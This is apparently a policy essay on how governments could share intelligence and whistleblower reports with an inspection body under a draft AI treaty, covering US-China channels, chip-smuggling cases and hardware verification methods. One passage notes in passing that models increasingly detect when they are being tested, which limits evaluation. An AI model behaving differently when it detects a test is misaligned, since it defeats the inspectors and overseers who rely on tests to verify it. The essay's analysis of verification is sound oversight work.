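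The draft treaty's Coalition Technical Body would have an Information Consolidation division to receive the intelligence members collected, protect their secrets and run confidential channels for whistleblowers. Members would be free to use national technical means, which the draft defines to include "cyber" and "signals" collection as well as satellites. They would promise not to interfere with each other's use of these means or deliberately hide things from them.

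Arms control treaties have contained similar promises not to interfere since the 1970s. These promises make sense for satellites, which a country can blind or avoid, but they are harder to apply to hacking. If China found American spyware on the network of a Chinese AI company, removing it would be ordinary security, but the United States might call the removal interference. The draft protects only collection consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, and governments disagree about how those principles apply to hacking.

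The draft's inspection body would also give information back, unlike UNMOVIC, which had a one-way rule. It would share details of declared training runs with the United States and China, whose inspectors would be present at the larger permitted runs.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The draft requires consensus for the Council's proactive decisions. If that requirement covers inspections, either country could block an inspection of one of its own companies, however good the other's intelligence was.

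### Who could receive it in December 2026?

No international body has the power to inspect AI developers. The United Nations General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel assesses published research and has no inspectors.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is probably the closest thing to an inspection body. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including models that American and Chinese companies offer in Europe. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code, and the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

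A government could give the AI Office a tip about what to ask for. But the Act's rules on evaluating general-purpose models do not mention searching data centres. The Act also excludes AI systems that serve only military or national security purposes, and it gives the office little power over a model never offered in Europe. The office could therefore more easily follow up a report that a company had concealed safety test results than one about a secret training run on another continent.

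National institutes have more technical expertise but fewer powers. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States test advanced models before release, mostly by agreement with the companies. Their governments can show them secret intelligence fairly easily, since it stays within one country. But an institute can do less to support its own government's accusations, because other governments may not believe an institute that belongs to the accuser. An international network of such institutes started in November 2024 with ten members, not including China. It works on common testing methods and has no right to inspect anyone.

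### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have talked about an emergency channel for AI for several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but the Chinese delegation quickly changed the subject to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap." Later that year the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in 2026, after the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that it alarmed both governments.

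The United States and China announced an agreement in September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a separate channel for incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

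The announcements left out most of what a government would want to know before using the channel. The Greek magazine InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the channel had no starting date, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify a message or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for reporting them to each other. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

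In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither purpose requires one side to show the other secret evidence of a violation.

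Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An intelligence agency that learned of a violation would therefore have no agreed text to compare it with and no monitoring body to report it to.

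On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new restrictions could test the improvement in relations.

Even if the channel works well, it is poorly suited to accusing a Chinese company of breaking a rule, because the recipient is the company's own government, which might warn the company or look for the source. The channel seems better suited to accidents. If an AI agent from a Chinese company were shutting down an American hospital's computers, the United States could use the hospital's records to describe the attack, and the Chinese government would have its own reasons to stop it.

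### What governments have said about AI companies so far

The United States has no inspection body to tell, so it has made most of its accusations about AI companies through the press and has published little evidence. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their answers, but he did not show the evidence.

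The company whose model was copied usually has the best evidence of distillation, because its servers record every account and question. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These figures are more informative than Sacks's statement, but outsiders could not check them without Anthropic's records.

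That April, a White House memorandum accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported that the State Department had also told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. China called the accusations groundless. The diplomats were trying to persuade an international audience, as the American envoys had in 1962, but the accusation concerned commercial copying, which no treaty forbids.

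American officials have made similar claims about chips. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces and had obtained large numbers of H100s despite American export controls. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to get more chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a weaker chip. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that answer, but the official spoke anonymously and gave readers no way to decide between the two accounts.

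In February 2026 another American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The official said the chips were probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew. The location would have been useful to inspectors, but none had the right to go there.

In November 2026, Bessent made the broader claim that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and gave this as a reason for American companies to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports no evidence from him for the claim.

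The United States may not have needed to show more. It can tighten its export controls without other countries' approval, so a bare conclusion is often enough to explain a decision it has already made. It has to produce better evidence when it takes someone to court. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and a newer chip, the H200. Prosecutors described false shipping papers and workers who replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But the case was against smugglers and did not establish which AI developers the chips were meant for.

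## Could it be shared on the terms used for nuclear evidence?

In February 2026 an American official said that DeepSeek's banned chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. If an inspection body for AI had existed, the United States could have given it the location in confidence. Governments have usually given nuclear intelligence to a few officials, who looked for their own evidence before a board of governments judged the case. The accused state could reply, though often without seeing all the evidence. After UNSCOM, UN inspectors in Iraq were also supposed to send nothing back to the governments that gave them intelligence. Nobody has tried these terms on AI developers, so any view of which would work has to be inferred from the nuclear record and from proposals.

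### Receiving a tip in confidence

Tips about a data centre could go to a few officials, much as tips about Iraq went to one expert under Blix. Carnegie and Carson found that small organisations with narrow tasks tend to keep secrets better than large ones, and that governments often share intelligence only with a short list of vetted staff. An AI inspection body could work the same way.

Theft would be a bigger problem. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. Those systems were still useful because they kept almost everyone else out. That is enough if the secrets concern a country without skilled hackers. In AI, the countries most able to break in would probably also host the developers the tips were about, so keeping everyone else out would achieve much less.

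The body's other files would be worth stealing too. Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, governments would have to give the body access to the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and copies of the models on request. Staff could review the code and data on site, and inspectors could not carry storage devices out. The treaty would also ban larger runs, so the newly trained models in the files should not be the most capable. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. An inspector might remember an idea that makes training cheaper, so these secrets are harder to protect during an inspection than a centrifuge is.

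Developers therefore have an honest reason to keep inspectors out, which makes a refusal hard to interpret. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute over shipbuilding in which South Korea would not reveal what its shipyards paid for inputs, saying that disclosure would put the shipyards at a disadvantage against competitors. The European Union could not tell whether that was true or an excuse.

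Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that an AI company is hiding something, and that a guilty company would refuse access 80% of the time. If an innocent company would refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 80%. If trade secrets lead innocent companies to refuse 30% of the time, a refusal raises the chance only to 40%.

### Corroboration without uranium particles

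The IAEA could test tips about Syria and Iran by looking for uranium particles. A training run leaves no comparable trace. It produces files, which a developer can copy elsewhere and delete, and the chips look the same afterwards.

Physical evidence would be much better for proving a violation if the data centre were undeclared. The draft treaty would require governments to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors who found 1,000 H100s in an undeclared building would have found a violation, whatever the chips had been doing. The duty to declare nuclear material works similarly. It let the IAEA's Board find Iran in non-compliance over undeclared uranium without proving that Iran had used it in a weapon. This seems a strong reason to base an AI agreement on declarations of hardware, even if the real worry is how people use the hardware.

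At a declared site, inspectors would depend mostly on records and interviews. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search may find a paper trail. Inspectors could also test a developer's models for abilities that the declared training does not explain. However, nobody can reliably predict how a given amount of training will affect a model's abilities, and models are increasingly able to detect tests. Scher therefore thinks that finding unexplained abilities could justify only further investigation.

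The evidence may also disappear quickly. Under the draft treaty, a government could first ask the accused government for clarification, which might take five days, and then obtain access to the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Even if the council approved at once, this could take six days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 23 days to reach the draft's limit on training, but a cluster of 4,000 needs slightly less than six. Inspectors could arrive to find the run finished and the chips back in permitted use.

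The accuser could skip the question and request an inspection immediately. During the 24 hours, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make the chips hard to remove, but it would not stop anyone from deleting files or sending them elsewhere over a network. If a government waited until its informant was safe, its evidence about a training run might be worthless.

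### Two rivals as judges

North Korea could argue with the IAEA's Board but could not veto its decision. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own companies, because Article X requires consensus in the Executive Council for every challenge inspection.

The United States and China would supply much of the intelligence and also host most of the leading AI developers. Other governments doubted American motives at the IAEA, but no American company stood to gain customers from an inspection of Yongbyon. Even an accurate American tip about a Chinese AI company could help that company's American competitors.

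Each country might still approve inspections of its own companies to keep the right to inspect the other's. The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, so neither could overwhelm the other with requests. But this bargain is least likely to hold when inspections are most needed, because a government with a secret project has the strongest reason to use its veto.

A third party could judge more impartially, and Baker and colleagues expect inspected countries to trust it more. But they point out that it would lack the major powers' intelligence and might take longer to set up. One compromise they suggest is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Another option, borrowed from the IAEA, is to let the technical staff announce that they were "not able to verify" compliance, even when the council had blocked an inspection.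 The draft doesn't give them this power. It would not get inspectors access to a site, but it would make a veto more embarrassing.

### Answering an accusation in five days

The draft treaty would give an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. The draft does not specify how much evidence the accuser must show, so an accused government could have to answer questions about documents it could not examine, as Iran did.

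Five days may be enough if the complaint concerns a building, since the owner can open the doors. It is much harder to show that no forbidden run took place at a data centre with 200,000 chips, because the owner would need complete records and a way to convince others they were genuine. The company would also depend on its government to make its case, since the dispute procedure covers only governments.

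A mistake could have serious consequences. If the council found a violation, it could make a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other members take "protective actions", which may be drastic and even pre-emptive. The draft assumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the accused could deny exceeding the limits but could not argue that they had a harmless reason for doing so.

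The Yugoslav tribunal's distinction between leads and proof would help here. It should work well for undeclared chips, which inspectors can find for themselves, but less well for a training run that left few records.

### What the draft treaty would send back

UNMOVIC promised its suppliers nothing in return for their tips, though Blix did not keep to this completely. Under Article X of the draft treaty, by contrast, the inspection body, called the Coalition Technical Body, "provides all information it receives or generates to the U ..." and "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC." Both countries would use this information in their own verification efforts, which would build on their intelligence agencies.

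The examples after the first of these sentences include declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and any other information relevant to compliance. On an ordinary reading, that last example covers a tip from an intelligence agency or a whistleblower.

The idea behind the clause is sensible. Scher and colleagues believe that each country will insist on verifying compliance through its own analysis. If the body could withhold information, each country might suspect it of protecting the other. Equal access removes that suspicion, and it has a precedent in the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their strategic weapons.

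The clause would also avoid part of what went wrong at UNSCOM. Iraq had not agreed to let the United States keep recordings of Iraqi officials, and other members of the Security Council did not receive them. Under the draft, each country would know in advance what the other would get.

But the clause would discourage either country from telling the body anything secret about the other. If the United States reported a hidden training run at a Chinese company, the body would have to pass the report to China, so the United States would probably keep its best evidence to itself. Carnegie and Carson compare the usual idea of an international organisation to a conveyor belt that passes information along, and argue that sensitive information needs a bank vault instead. Under the draft, the body could not keep such information from the accused government.

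Other parts of the draft conflict with the clause. The body must take precautions to protect state secrets, and it may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when "strictly necessary". The commentary says that intelligence services need assurance that sharing will pose minimal risk to their methods. It also recommends learning from the common rule against passing on shared intelligence without the supplier's permission. A lawyer might treat whistleblower protection as an exception to the general duty to share, but the draft does not say which provision prevails. Removing the whistleblower's name would give little protection if only 20 people knew what the report described.

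Third countries would face a different risk. Every member would have to give the body a list of its larger chip clusters and their locations, and update it at least every 90 days. The United States and China would both receive these lists. Scher and colleagues say that concentrating chips in fewer places makes them easier to watch and "disable if necessary". A smaller country would therefore be giving two foreign militaries something close to a target list, without an equal right to see their lists. Iraq had a similar problem when inspectors recorded the missile factories that American and British aircraft later bombed.

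The simplest fix would be for the body to share declarations and inspection results with both countries, but pass on a tip only if its supplier agreed. The body could not safely reassure the other country by announcing how many tips it was withholding. If China learned that the body was withholding one tip about a Chinese company, and China had not supplied it, China could easily guess who had.

### A data centre and an employee

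The simple rule for disclosure weighs the extra chance of action against the extra chance of losing the source. Suppose again that action is worth 100 and the source 80. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Case and option | Rise in probability of action | Probability of losing the source | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre: give the location to the inspection body | 0.30 | 0.02 | +28.4 |
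| Data centre: publish the picture | 0.40 | 0.05 | +36 |
| Training run: a few officials keep the report | 0.30 | 0.30 | +6 |
| Training run: the body passes the report to both countries | 0.30 | 0.80 | −34 |
| Training run: publish the report | 0.40 | 0.90 | −32 |

In the first case, a satellite has photographed a large undeclared data centre. The owner already knows satellites pass overhead, so the government has little to lose, and publishing looks slightly better than telling only the inspection body. But publishing warns the owner, who may delete records or move chips before inspectors arrive. If this warning reduced the rise in the probability of action from 0.40 to 0.30, publishing would be worth only +26, and the government would do better to tell the inspectors first.

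In the second case, an employee tells a foreign government about a forbidden training run at a declared site, and only 20 people know of the run. Sharing this confidentially with the inspection body is barely worthwhile, even if the body keeps the secret and checks the site during routine inspections. If the body has to tell the employee's own government, sharing does about as much harm as publishing, because that government is the most able to find the source and gets the report either way.

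The net value depends heavily on how many people know about the run. If 300 people knew, and the chance of losing the source through confidential sharing were only 0.05, the net value would rise from +6 to +26. But one employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. If the body discounted the report for that reason and the rise in the probability of action fell to 0.15, the net value would be −9.

The calculation treats the employee only as a source worth 80 to a foreign government. An employee who might go to prison could reasonably value staying hidden much more than that, and a government that uses the rule should not make that choice for them.

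### Scarce inspections and false accusations

Tips would be valuable partly because inspections would be scarce. Suppose a country has 500 buildings that could hold an undeclared cluster, and one of them does. Twenty random inspections have a 4% chance of finding it. If intelligence narrows the list to 40 buildings, the chance rises to 50%.

Sharing intelligence this way could also deter violations. A developer that would gain 10 from an undetected project and lose 30 if inspectors caught it would go ahead at a 4% risk of being caught, but not at 50%. The developer only needs to know that foreign agencies may share their findings with inspectors who can act on them, even if it doesn't know what those findings are. This argument depends on a council that approves inspections, so under the draft treaty it would apply mainly to developers whose own government did not want to protect them.

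An accuser can also misuse a tip. A government might request an inspection to look inside a competitor's data centre, or to make customers distrust that competitor. The draft treaty would let the inspected country approve the inspectors, who could report only what was relevant to the agreement. These limits would make commercial espionage harder but would do little to reduce the damage from a false accusation that became public.

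Paying whistleblowers can encourage false reports as well as true ones. Baker and colleagues would reduce this risk by paying only when somebody can confirm the allegation independently. This rule is reasonable for undeclared chips, which inspectors can count, but it may be unfair to an honest employee who reports a training run after the developer has deleted the records.

Scher also warns that governments could use poorly designed verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Such verification would give security services an excuse to watch researchers closely, which would make it easier to discover who had spoken to inspectors. The danger to insiders therefore seems the strongest objection to copying the nuclear terms, since often only an insider would know about a hidden run.

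### Evidence that needs no spy

An inspection body would need fewer secrets if developers could prove what their chips were doing. One approach is confidential computing, in which a chip runs only approved code and keeps the data hidden from outsiders. An inspector could then test a model without seeing its contents, and the owner could not secretly change the test. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could resist a well-resourced government.

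Baker and colleagues compare several methods that could replace some secret intelligence.

| Substitute | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept by the chips | What work each declared chip has done | Somebody may have tampered with the chip or its design |
| Taps on connections between chips | Whether the data they exchange fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
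| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Whether the chips did more work than the owner declared | Imprecise, and may require millions of sensors |
| Protected whistleblowing | Hidden sites, false records and forbidden runs | A violator can limit knowledge to a few loyal people |

The technical methods would work rather like nuclear accounting. The owner declares everything its chips have done, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides have secured. If the results match and the declared work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, little time is left for a hidden run. Both sides could examine the method in advance, so the accused would know much more about the evidence than Iran did about the alleged studies.

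Accounting for "nearly all" of the computing could still miss too much. At a data centre with 200,000 H100s, a 1% error would leave the work of 2,000 chips unexplained, and those chips could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about 12 days. Sensors would be much more useful under a looser limit, and Baker and colleagues think they suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

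Protected whistleblowing needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could check the developer's declarations against what they know about their own work. They would visit the inspectors regularly, for the same length of time each visit. The two sides would agree beforehand on what an employee could reveal, to protect trade secrets. The American financial regulator already rewards whistleblowers with 10–30% of the penalties it collects and, according to Scher, has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

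A government running a hidden project could still break its promise to protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues mention that if AI takes over much of the engineering, it could be trained to report violations itself. A developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also be potential whistleblowers.

Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they studied needed years of work, and two years later the technical ones were still not ready. In June 2026 Scher listed 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research and concluded that the methods for checking how chips are used, in particular, needed significant further development. Those methods would also cover only the chips that inspectors knew about. Scher thought whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects.

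Some projects might be too small for the sensors or satellites to detect. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The analysis found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of those methods. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Unless someone publishes the results, an inspection body might learn of such a project only from an intercept or someone who worked on it.
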